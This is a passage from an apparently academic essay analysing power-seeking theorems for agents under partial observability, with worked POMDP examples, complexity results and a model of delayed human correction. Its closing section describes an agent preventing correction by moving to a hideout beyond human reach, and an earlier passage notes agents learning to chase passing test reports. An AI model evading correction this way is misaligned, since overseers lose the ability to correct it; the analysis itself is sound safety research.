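Their Theorem 3.6 states that, in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many parameters then favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove this, suppose $k$ parameters in an orbit favour $A$. Each of the $n$ rearrangements turns them into $k$ different parameters that favour $B$. These $n$ sets do not overlap, so at least $nk$ parameters favour $B$.

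One of their examples has a parameter from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses $A$ only when the parameter is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives $n=5$. An agent that chooses $A$ for every parameter value is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The second condition depends on which parameters developers would actually use. If they would only use parameters that favour $A$, the swapped parameters are not allowed and the theorem does not apply. For a language-model agent, the user's instruction is a natural choice of parameter, since changing it can make the agent pursue a different result. But an agent trained to refuse certain instructions cannot be redirected by them, so one would have to check the condition for the instructions and outcomes in question.

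Theorem A.13 connects this to outcome lotteries without using states or observations. It covers any agent whose probability of choosing from a set of lotteries depends only on how many lotteries are available and on their expected utilities. A set $B$ must contain $n$ copies of a set $A$, made by swapping outcomes, that do not interfere with one another. Each swap must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. Swapping outcomes together with their utilities does not change any expected utility, so the agent's choices move with the outcomes. Therefore, at least $n$ times as many variants of any utility function favour $B$ as favour $A$.

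Turner and Tadepalli apply this to several kinds of agent, using three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In the terms used earlier, $A$ contains z, and $B$ contains x and y:

- An agent that minimises utility favours going in four of the six assignments, just like one that maximises it.
- A "Boltzmann-rational" agent chooses better outcomes more often, with probabilities proportional to $e^{u/T}$. With the temperature $T$ set to 1, it ends up with x or y about 99.3% of the time even when z is worth 5, and with z 99.3% of the time when z is worth 10. The count is again four to two.
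- A satisficing agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It always goes when z is worth 0, and is equally likely to go or stay in the other four assignments.

The satisficing agent meets the theorem's inequality because no assignment makes it favour staying, but its tendency is weaker than the other agents' because most assignments leave it evenly split.

### Leaving the first room

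Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure, to show how the theorem might apply to a complex environment. They define the reward on observations, meaning what appears on the game screen. Their analysis combines proofs with less formal arguments, which affects how much it establishes about trained agents.

Turner and Tadepalli first consider an agent that maximises the reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000, where each possible screen can have any reward. Some screens can appear then only if the agent has left the first room. Turner and Tadepalli argue, without counting them, that these screens far outnumber the rest, because leaving makes other rooms, scores and collections of items possible. Assuming this, they prove that for any reward function, the agent leaves under at least $n$ times as many variants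 as it stays under, where $n$ is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

The last screen does not always show whether the player left, because a player could leave, come back and finish on a screen that was also reachable by staying. The proof shows that the probability of leaving is at least as high as the probability of ending on a screen reachable only by leaving. Counting only those screens can understate how often the player leaves but never overstate it.

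Real reward functions are usually much simpler than a separate number for every screen. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward function that adds up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three shows that at least three times as many assignments of values favour leaving as favour staying. Their proof, in an appendix, is for an agent that maximises the reward, and it again relies on an informal claim about how many screens require leaving.

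For agents that learn to play, the argument is only semi-formal. DQN, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so changing their values cannot redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods in general become more retargetable as they improve. This is plausible for a game where exploration is the main obstacle, but they do not prove it for any algorithm that learns to play it.

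They do have a proof for a much simpler learner, which tries five actions over 100 trials and then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If it explores at random in a fraction $\epsilon$ of trials, it misses the best action with probability at most $(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$, or about 8% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Its choices are retargetable from any one action to the other four.

That result does not always favour survival. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder on its first move. Most variants favour one of the four fatal moves if the reward depends on the first move itself, but favour climbing down if it depends on the final screen. As in the pixel example, the conclusion depends on whether the goal concerns actions or their results. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

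Their theorem does not require a finite environment, but they say they do not see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

### Turner's objection to his own argument

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his 2021 argument. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He put nearly the same note at the top of a companion post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. In both notes he warned that reading the post could harm people's intuitions about the subject.

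His reason was that he had treated reward functions as if they were the goals of trained agents. In practice, training usually uses the reward to calculate how to adjust a neural network. An agent rewarded whenever a test report shows a pass might learn to pursue working code or passing reports, or it might learn habits that fit no single goal. Trained agents are also not optimal. Counting the reward functions whose optimal policies keep options open therefore reveals little about the agents that training with those rewards would produce.

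This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but the mathematics still applies to any agent that compares outcome lotteries by expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable trained agents may pursue internal goals, and that different reward functions would lead to different goals. If so, the count could apply to those goals, but someone would still have to show how training selects them. One can also defend studying optimal agents as a limiting case. If a design would be dangerous when optimised perfectly, its developers need a reason to expect training to stop short of that point.

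In his note, Turner recommends his work with Tadepalli as a more realistic treatment of reward. There, reward is an input to training, and the theorem is about how many inputs produce each behaviour. This avoids confusing reward with a goal, but it does not show whether any particular training process is retargetable.

### Decision trees and free information

Tarsney assigns utilities to final outcomes, so he does not need to treat a training reward as a goal. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption. His agent moves through a finite decision tree until it reaches an outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines the branch at others. A POMDP with a fixed number of steps fits this format if the tree has a choice point for each history and a chance point for each new observation.

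Tarsney describes the earlier theorems, including Turner and Tadepalli's, as assuming that agents maximise, or have been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. The MDP results do assume this, but Theorem A.13 does not. The more important difference is that Turner and Tadepalli count variants and include agents that do not maximise utility, while Tarsney derives probabilities for a maximiser whose goals are unknown.

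His result about a position that offers everything another does, and more, has a geometric proof. Because the agent can randomise between plans, the lotteries available from each position form a convex set. For any lottery outside the smaller set, some utility function ranks it above everything inside. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so an agent with a random utility function has a positive probability of strictly preferring the larger set. It can never strictly prefer the smaller set, because the larger one contains all the same lotteries.

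Tarsney applies this to free information. An agent can always ignore free information, so having it never removes a lottery from the agent's options and often adds some. In the directory problem, an agent that cannot check has the same probability of deleting a scratch copy as of deleting live data. With a free check, it could delete only after a favourable result, which would remove 85% of scratch copies and 15% of live ones. A random agent is therefore strictly more likely to choose a position where it can check for free. An agent that already sees the state gains nothing from the check.

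The result depends on checks carrying no penalty. If each check carries a penalty, the outcomes the agent can achieve with checking no longer include all those it could achieve without it. The same is true if the goal depends on the transcript, because each check leaves a record there.

Tarsney also strengthens the result for relabelled copies. If a copy of one position's lotteries lies inside the range of another's, with room to spare in every direction, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with the wider range. This condition rules out cases like his earlier example, where an extra lottery gives no advantage.

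He does not analyse preferences an agent may have about its own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should consider an aversion as likely as an attraction, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. The pixel example shows that this tendency is not guaranteed. It disappears when utilities can depend on actions in any way and both branches allow the same number of action sequences.

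Tarsney's proof that power cannot rank every pair of options applies even when only outcomes matter. It uses two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three at a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless does better by ruling out the worthless one, which raises its chance of a perfect outcome from 5/6 to 1. An agent that values only one outcome does better by making that outcome more likely, which raises its chance of getting it from 1/3 to 1/2. Neither description specifies which outcomes the agent likes, yet the two agents make opposite choices, so no measure of power can predict both. An observer would first need to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please,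 which depends on how it came to have its goals.

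## Proofs that work through belief states, and where they stop

Proofs that use outcome lotteries avoid the problem of hidden states by leaving states out. A more direct approach keeps the states and applies the power theorems to the belief MDP, which resembles the fully observed problems that Turner and colleagues studied. Their theorem does not apply unchanged, because the rewards in a belief MDP depend on one another.

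Suppose hidden state x has a reward of 10 and hidden state y has a reward of 0. An agent that considers x and y equally likely expects a reward of 5. The counting proof swaps rewards between states. If it swapped the reward for being certain of x with the reward for the even split, being certain of x would be worth 5, being certain of y would still be worth 0, and the even split would be worth 10. An agent with those rewards would prefer being unsure, and no rewards for x and y could produce them. The proof therefore has to swap the rewards of hidden states and let the rewards of beliefs follow from them.

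### Counting visits to hidden states

For this, each plan needs a record of how often it takes the agent to each hidden state. Write $b_t$ for the agent's belief at time $t$, as a list of probabilities. Starting from belief $b_0$, a policy $\pi$ produces the belief visit distribution

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,b_0}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[b_t]$$

If the agent's model is correct, averaging its beliefs at time $t$ over everything it might have observed gives the true probability of each hidden state at that time. The formula therefore gives the discounted visits to each hidden state, and a policy's value is again the sum over states of those visits times the state's reward.

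The counting proof then works as before, provided that the visit distributions available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another. For an optimal agent, the proof still holds even if there are infinitely many beliefs and policies, because with finitely many hidden states, bounded rewards and discounting, each action has a well-defined best value and each orbit is finite. The difficulty is finding a POMDP in which the copy exists.

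### A case with no useful observations

An unpublished worked case applies this method to a POMDP with nine hidden states, two actions and a single observation, which carries no information. Six of the states are terminal, so the agent can never leave them. The following version uses transitions chosen for illustration and has the kind of symmetry the method needs.

From the start, left leads to a middle state s₁ and right leads to a middle state s₂. At s₁, going left leads to x₁ with probability 0.7 and to y₁ with probability 0.3, while going right leads to x₂ or y₂ with the same probabilities. At s₂, both actions lead to x₃ or y₃, again with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The agent never finds out which terminal state it has reached, so its final belief is always a 70/30 split. With $\gamma=0.9$, every plan makes one visit to the start, and the other discounted visits are:

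| Plan | Visits to a middle state | Visits to terminal states |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.9 to s₁ | 5.67 to x₁, 2.43 to y₁ |
| Left, then right | 0.9 to s₁ | 5.67 to x₂, 2.43 to y₂ |
| Right, then either | 0.9 to s₂ | 5.67 to x₃, 2.43 to y₃ |

Suppose only the terminal states have rewards. Swapping x₃ with x₁ and y₃ with y₁ turns the last plan into the first and leaves the middle one unchanged. Swapping x₃ with x₂ and y₃ with y₂ turns the last plan into the middle one and leaves the first unchanged. So by Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13, at least twice as many variants of any reward function favour starting left as favour starting right. Because the theorem requires only expected utilities, the result also covers agents that choose better plans more often without always choosing the best.

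The two-to-one guarantee depends on the middle states having no rewards. If they had rewards, each swap would also have to exchange s₁ with s₂, which would turn one left-hand plan into a route through s₂ to a place that s₂ does not lead to. Theorem A.13 would then no longer apply, because it requires each swap to preserve the agent's full set of options. The simpler counting proof would still guarantee that at least as many variants favour left as right.

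With only one possible observation, no plan can depend on what the agent sees, so every plan is a fixed sequence of actions. More informative observations would not help the agent in this version, because it knows where it is until it makes its last choice and could not use anything it learned afterwards. The case confirms that a belief MDP fits the theorem's format, but it avoids the main difficulty of partial observability, which is that the best action may depend on something the agent cannot see.

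### Exits the agent cannot tell apart

The three-outcome case with a hidden coin at the junction does have this difficulty. The sign there is now right with probability $q \ge 1/2$ instead of a fixed 85%. The following is a constructed illustration, not a published theorem.

An agent that goes should follow the sign towards whichever of x and y it prefers. Going is then worth $q$ times the better of the two plus $1-q$ times the worse. Call the three values high, middle and low, or $h>m>l$. If z has the high value, the agent stays, and if z has the low value, it goes. Each of these accounts for two of the six assignments. In the other two, z has the middle value, and the agent goes if

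$$qh+(1-q)l>m,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q>\frac{m-l}{h-l}$$

This explains why an 85% reliable sign was good enough for the values 10, 5 and 0, where the threshold is 0.5, but not for 10, 9 and 0, where it is 0.9. For any reliability $q$ below 1, some values have a threshold above $q$. So if the sign can be wrong, it is no longer true that at least half the variants of every reward function favour going.

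A weaker claim still holds if the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The value of z is the lowest with probability 1/3, in which case the agent goes. It is the middle value with probability 1/3, and is then equally likely to be anywhere between the other two, so going is best with probability $q$. The total chance that going is best is $(1+q)/3$, which is 0.67 with a perfect sign, 0.62 at 85% reliability and 0.50 with a useless sign.

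This depends on the distribution of goals. An agent that likes two outcomes equally and dislikes the third stays in two thirds of the arrangements, for any $q$ below 1. It gives up the certain outcome, z, only if z is the one it dislikes. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the others goes in two thirds of the arrangements. Even in this small case, whether an agent is easy or hard to please decides the result, as it already limited Tarsney's ranking of positions by power.

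Adding more exits does not restore the original tendency. If the agent could see where each exit led, the chance that going was best would approach 100% as the number of exits grew. If instead the sign leads the agent to the exit it wants 85% of the time and to a random one otherwise, that chance levels off below 100%. With uniform rewards and very many exits, the best outcome is worth nearly 1 and a random one is worth 0.5 on average, so going is worth about 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. This leaves z better about 7.5% of the time, even if more exits are added. The very large ratios in the pixel example require an agent that can reliably pick out the history it wants.

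Relabelling fails here because it changes the names of the outcomes in a lottery but not their probabilities. Suppose staying were as uncertain as following an 85% sign, with an 85% chance of z and a 15% chance of a fourth outcome w. Swapping z with x and w with y would then give an exact copy, and at least as many variants would favour going as staying. A more accurate sign at the junction would also work. With a 90% sign, the agent could produce an 85/15 split by deliberately disobeying the sign one time in sixteen.

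In this example, the theorem still holds if the agent can control the result at least as well on the branch with more outcomes as on the branch with fewer. Shutdown may not meet this condition, because stopping often has a more predictable result than carrying on. But hiding the state does not affect the argument from actual inclusion, in which an agent that stays on reproduces the result of shutdown by doing nothing.

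Partial observability can also give the agent a new reason to keep its options open. If it committed to an exit before reading the sign, it would be guessing blindly, and its choice would be worth the average of x and y. Waiting to read the sign adds $(q-\tfrac12)$ times the difference between the better and the worse outcome, which is 3.5 if the outcomes are worth 10 and 0 and $q$ is 0.85. Waiting is at least as good for every goal, so the argument doesn't require counting variants. If the agent could already see the coin, it would lose nothing by committing at once.

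### The POWER of a belief

Turner and colleagues define POWER for states. The natural extension to a belief uses the best value attainable from that belief and subtracts the reward the agent expects immediately:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(b,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[V_R^*(b,\gamma)-\sum_s b(s)R(s)\Big]$$

Since more information never makes an optimal agent worse off, the best value from a belief is at most the belief-weighted average of the best values from the states, for any one reward function. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives this average as an upper bound that a program can compute quickly, because it requires solving only the underlying MDP. Subtracting the same expected reward from both sides and averaging over goals gives

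$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(b,\gamma)\le\sum_s b(s)\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)$$

The gap between the two sides is a value of information, meaning the extra reward per step the agent would get, averaged over its possible goals, if it could see the state from then on. The gap is zero if, for each goal, one plan is best in every state the agent considers possible.

With uniform rewards, the better of x and y is worth 2/3 on average and the worse 1/3. The POWER of the junction is 2/3 if the agent can see the coin and $(1+q)/3$ after it reads the sign. This equals the chance that going is best, because a uniform reward for z falls below any value between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that value. At 85% reliability the POWER is 0.62, which is 0.05 lower than if the agent could see the coin, and this difference is the value of information. With a useless sign the POWER falls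 to 0.50, the same as the POWER of z, so having two outcomes that the agent cannot choose between gives it no more POWER than having one.

The power-seeking action can still be the worse choice under most reward assignments. If the six assignments of 10, 9 and 0 are equally likely and the sign is 85% reliable, POWER is 8.67 at the junction and 6.33 at z. Going is therefore power-seeking by Turner's definition, even though staying is better in four of the six assignments. Going gains 9.85 when z is worth 0 but loses only 0.5 when z is worth 9 and 2.35 when z is worth 10, so going is better on average.

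The extension also deals with the objection that someone with a lottery ticket does not have the power to win just because some ticket will. A safe with four buttons and a secret ten-press code has 1,048,576 possible codes. If the agent can see the code as part of the state, an optimal agent opens the safe every time, and the contents count as within reach when POWER is calculated. An agent that does not know the code and has one attempt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, and the POWER of its belief is correspondingly small.

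A belief's POWER can rise without any physical change. POWER is convex in the belief because the optimal value is convex and the expected immediate reward is linear. A free observation that doesn't change the state therefore never lowers expected POWER. Looking at the sign raises expected POWER from 0.50 to 0.62, which makes looking a power-seeking action. Tarsney relates his result on free information to Good's Theorem of 1966, which holds that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser.

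Reversibility guarantees less under partial observability. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. This difference nearly vanishes for a patient agent. But if two agents stand at the same junction and only one read the sign before it fell down, their POWER would differ by 0.12 at every discount rate, and walking back and forth would not remove the difference.

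Estimates of POWER for a larger POMDP would probably rely on approximations that ignore some of the uncertainty. QMDP, a common one, assumes the agent will see the state after its next action, while the fast informed bound assumes it will see the state one step late. Hauskrecht proves that the QMDP update always gives a value at least as high as the fast informed update, which in turn gives a value at least as high as the exact update. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) describes both bounds as popular because they are tractable, but usually loose. At the start of the hidden-coin case, QMDP values going at 0.67, as if the coin would be visible at the junction. It would overstate the agent's POWER and assign no value to the sign.

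### Unknown dynamics as a hidden state

An agent that does not know how its environment works can treat the correct model as another hidden variable. Each hidden state then pairs the state of the world with the model that governs it. The agent's belief about the model changes over time, although the model itself stays fixed.

Suppose the agent in the directory problem thinks it equally likely that errors are independent and that the second check always repeats the first. Two favourable results then have probability 0.7225 for a scratch copy with independent errors and 0.85 for a scratch copy with repeated ones. For live data, the probabilities are 0.0225 and 0.15. The belief in scratch after two favourable results is

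$$\frac{0.7225+0.85}{0.7225+0.85+0.0225+0.15}\approx 0.90$$

This is just under the 10/11 the agent needs before deleting, so it should stop. The penalty for checking further raises how sure the agent must be at the outset that the errors are independent. With at most two checks allowed, it must be about 83% sure for checking to be worthwhile. If two checks ever disagree, the agent can rule out the repeating model, so it can learn about the dynamics from ordinary observations.

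The inequality for POWER also applies here. An agent unsure of its model has at most the average of the POWER it would have if it knew both the state and the model. This bound quantifies the difficulty that the appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* raised about agents still learning their environment. Such an agent also has a reason to experiment, since an observation that distinguishes between the models can raise its POWER.

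The method requires a list of candidate models that includes the true one. If the true model is missing, the agent can calculate a high POWER that it does not have, just as the agent with the misleading label overvalued its plan. The list is also rarely finite. A transition probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so even a world with two states has infinitely many hidden states when its dynamics are unknown.

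*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) studies how to recover an environment's transition probabilities from the way a capable agent pursues a range of goals. It extends its main theorem to agents that respond to observations instead of states. In one example, an agent on a short line of positions sometimes fails to detect where it is. It moves left when it can see its position and right when it cannot. The theorem suggests that an agent with wide competence must have captured something about the environment's dynamics, but it assumes the agent is already competent and does not address which options the agent keeps open.

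### How hard it is to find the best plan

These arguments assume an agent that finds its best plan, which is far harder when the state is hidden. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, compare planning in MDPs and POMDPs whose dimensions, such as the number of states and steps, are all at most $K$. Planning in an MDP takes on the order of $K^4$ operations. In a POMDP, the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A planner can use beliefs instead of histories, but a fine enough grid of beliefs also has exponentially many points.

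As Dobson and colleagues recount, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, even if observations are deterministic. Such planning is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, and no known method solves all such problems in less than exponential time. Restricting the agent to policies that react only to the current observation does not help much, because finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

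*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value, for either discounted or average reward. For average reward, no algorithm can even approximate the best value, including in POMDPs with no observations. Such an algorithm could also determine whether an arbitrary computer program ever halts. A planner can still approximate the best discounted value by ignoring the distant future. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 100 steps add less than 0.0003 to the value.

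These results do not refute the counting proof, because the proof does not require computing a best plan. If one branch contains a copy of another, the comparison holds even if nobody can work out the value of either. But the results weaken the link between the theorem and a real agent, which will usually compare only a short list of plans it has thought of, so the options that matter to its choice are the ones on that list. This limitation also applies to Turner and Tadepalli's agents that do not optimise, because Theorem A.13 still has them choose according to the expected utilities of all the available lotteries.

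Worst-case results also give little information about problems with helpful structure. Dobson and colleagues study "$\rho$-decodable" POMDPs, where some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state. The directory check meets this condition with $\rho=0.85$, since the agent can believe the result. In the nine-state case with one observation, no rule can do better than a random guess, so $\rho$ is 1/9.

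Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in a running time of at most

$$\text{poly(input size)}\cdot\left(\frac{C_1AOSH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

Here $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of actions, observations and states, $H$ is the number of steps, and the $C$s are constants. The proof works because, over about $\log(1/\delta)/\rho$ steps, at least one guess is right with probability $1-\delta$. For 99% confidence, this takes about 6 steps if $\rho$ is 0.85 and 46 if it is 0.1. If the agent knew which guess was right, it could forget everything before it. It doesn't, so it tracks recent actions and observations, along with the probability that the last correct guess came one step ago, two steps ago, and so on.

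An earlier algorithm by Golowich and colleagues (2022) required "observability", meaning that different beliefs about the state must lead to sufficiently different mixtures of observations. This requires at least as many observations as states. Dobson and colleagues show that observability implies decodability, and that a standard linear programme can measure how decodable a POMDP is, whereas measuring observability is NP-hard.

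Even so, a running time of this kind grows roughly like $K^{\log K}$. For $K=1{,}000$, this is about $10^{30}$ operations, ignoring constants, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^K$. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do substantially better for all decodable POMDPs. A server seen through a command line is probably not decodable in any useful sense, since a vast number of different disks could produce the same file listing. A modeller would first have to merge all states whose differences don't matter to the task.

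### Learning the model

Planning algorithms start with a known model, but learning that model can be hard even when planning is trivial. In the safe example, an agent that knows the code only has to press ten buttons. If the agent doesn't know the code and the safe gives no feedback until the tenth press, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average. No learning algorithm can do better, because each failed attempt rules out only one code. Lengthening the code by one press multiplies the average by four.

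If the safe clicks after each correct press, the agent can work out the code one press at a time, making at most three mistakes per press and so at most 30 failed attempts. If the click were right only 85% of the time, the agent would need to repeat some attempts, but the exponential growth would not return.

Learning theorists have proved more generally that the number of trials needed grows only polynomially if observations distinguish the hidden states well enough, a condition often called "weakly revealing". Learning is also manageable if a short stretch of recent history determines the state. These guarantees mostly concern how much experience an agent needs, and using that experience can still require a lot of computation.

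### Cases without a theorem

No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend the power results to POMDPs in general. Tarsney's 2025 results come closest, because his decision trees can represent any finite POMDP with informative observations. But applying them requires writing out the tree and checking whether one set of lotteries contains another. A general theorem still needs a condition on the POMDP's transitions and observations that guarantees the inclusion or the copy. The hidden-coin case suggests that this condition would have to compare how well informed the agent is on each branch.

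A theorem about near-copies, which Turner and colleagues left to future work, would be even more useful. In the hidden-coin case, a sign that is right 99% of the time breaks the symmetry completely, yet the chance that going is best falls only from 0.667 to 0.663. Any such theorem would have to assume something about the distribution of goals, because with an imperfect sign the original claim always fails for some reward functions.

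Infinite state spaces are a separate problem, which Turner and Tadepalli left open. With infinitely many hidden states, a reward function can have infinitely many variants, so it is no longer obvious what "most" of them means. The set of possible texts can be finite, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context limit of 100,000 tokens allow about $10^{500{,}000}$ contexts. But the text is only what the agent observes. The world behind it includes users, networks and other machines, and nobody can list its states.

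Similarly, the proofs do not cover agents with learned dynamics, because the space of possible models is usually infinite. Treating the model as hidden also assumes that the agent updates a stated prior by Bayes' rule. A trained neural network might approximate such an agent, but the power theorems do not show that it does.

The MDP theorem on shutdown uses long-run average reward. It relies on each policy being a fixed table of actions, which makes the agent settle into a lasting pattern of states. In a POMDP, the best policy may need an ever longer memory, and the agent may never settle into such a pattern. The counting argument would still work if one branch were an exact relabelled copy of another, but no known result allows comparing only where the agent can end up.

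## Proofs about hidden goals and unequal information

An agent that sees the whole world still faces a POMDP if it does not know its goal. The hidden part of the state is then the reward function, which stays fixed while the agent acts. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analyse such a case and find that the best plan depends directly on POWER. They do not need to count goals, because the distribution over goals represents the agent's own uncertainty instead of an observer's.

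### Learning the goal late

Turner and colleagues use a model they call a delayed specification assistance game. An assistance game is a shared-payoff game in which the human knows the goal and the AI assistant is uncertain about it. In this version, the assistant learns nothing about its goal until a random time, when the human corrects its course by revealing the entire reward function. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer, who should wait close to many likely customers.

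After the correction, the assistant follows an optimal policy for the goal it has learned. Theorem 2.7 concerns what it should do before. Write $\mathcal D$ for the distribution over goals, $\bar R(s)$ for the average reward of state $s$ under that distribution, and $t$ for the time of the correction. The expected return of any plan, scaled to a reward per step, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_t,\gamma)\big]$$

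The proof splits the return into the parts earned before and after the correction. Before the correction, the assistant cannot fit its actions to the true goal, so only the average reward of each state matters. Afterward, the assistant gets the best value attainable for the true goal. Averaged over goals, this value is the POWER of the state the assistant is in when the correction comes, apart from scaling and that state's own reward.

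The three-outcome case shows the trade-off. Suppose the agent knows that x, y and z are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, but considers all six orders equally likely. Suppose also that it can wait at the junction and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it settles at z, it collects 5 per step on average, and a correction cannot help because the agent cannot leave. If it waits, it collects nothing until the correction and then moves to the better of x and y, which is worth 8.33 per step on average.

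| Chance of correction at each step | Plan | Reward up to the correction | POWER term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Settle at z | 1.38 | 3.12 | 4.50 |
| 25% | Wait at the junction | 0 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| 10% | Settle at z | 2.37 | 2.13 | 4.50 |
| 10% | Wait at the junction | 0 | 3.55 | 3.55 |

Keeping options open is therefore best only if the correction is likely to come soon. As the expected delay grows without limit, maximising the average reward becomes optimal. If every state has the same average reward, the first term is the same for every plan, so the agent should maximise expected POWER alone.

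### A fixed chance of correction

In the table, the chance of correction is the same at every step. Theorem 2.9 shows that with a fixed chance $p$, the best behaviour before the correction is an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP, with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ and reward

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big]$$

In the example, the average optimal value is 50 at z and 75 at the junction. The new reward is therefore $5(1-p)+50p$ at z and $75p$ at the junction. Waiting is better when $p$ exceeds 1/6, meaning the agent expects the correction within six steps on average.

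The reduction works because the agent's belief about its goal stays the same until the correction. The chance of correction is also the same at every step, so how long the agent has waited gives no information about how much longer it will wait. The agent therefore needs to know only the physical state. If it knew that the correction would come at step ten, its best action could also depend on the time.

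This avoids the worst-case difficulty of planning in a POMDP, but the agent still has to find the average optimal value of each state, which means solving the MDP for many possible goals. Designers would also have to specify $\mathcal D$, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice.

### Side effects in two gridworlds

The formula resembles an earlier method for discouraging side effects, attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it for agents whose designers may have specified the wrong reward. The designers add $n$ auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. In the version that the 2022 experiments use, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

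$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best value attainable for auxiliary goal $i$ after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues show that their game's solution has a similar form. The agent's reward is the average reward minus a penalty for losing optimal value compared with a baseline policy. The penalty's weight is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of correction per step, so a 25% chance gives a weight of 1/3. They do not prove that AUP itself solves the game.

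Their experiments use two small grids in which an agent should reach a goal cell. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. The researchers trained one agent on the goal reward alone and another with AUP, using 20 random auxiliary goals. Each agent acted for ten steps before a correction revealed a goal that neither had seen in training. Its score was the discounted reward for those ten steps plus the best value attainable from the state it had reached.

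The table gives the AUP agent's lead over the ordinary agent:

| Goal revealed at step ten | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: average lead over 1,000 goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random goals: median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random goals: share on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal cell without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact reverse of that goal | −2 | −20 |

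The last two rows show the value of keeping an option open most clearly. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner if the designer turns out to want that, losing only a little by starting late, whereas an agent that has already pushed it cannot undo the mistake. The leads of 472 and 495 are so large partly because a penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500 at the discount factor of 0.996 used here. Each lead therefore probably reflects a single irreversible mistake.

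These two goals are also easy tests for AUP, because its designers had such cases in mind. The random goals are a fairer test, and in Damage the AUP agent did no better than the ordinary agent on about half of them. The researchers could not explain why the two grids differed. The experiment supports the score as a measure of side effects in worlds small enough to solve exactly, but it does not test whether trained agents in larger worlds would balance reward against POWER as the theorems describe.

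### When the agent can avoid correction

The theorems assume that the agent cannot affect when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail in a world the agent shares with people. An agent that seeks POWER may prevent its designers from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective, or may go so far away that they cannot easily reach it.

Suppose we add a hideout to the three-outcome case. From there the agent can reach x, y or z in one step, but the human cannot contact it. An agent that knew its goal could always get 10 per step from the hideout, so the hideout has more POWER than the junction. The formula gives the hideout a reward of $90p$, compared with $75p$ for the junction. With $p$ at 25%, an agent that relied on the formula would go to the hideout and wait for a correction that the human could not deliver.

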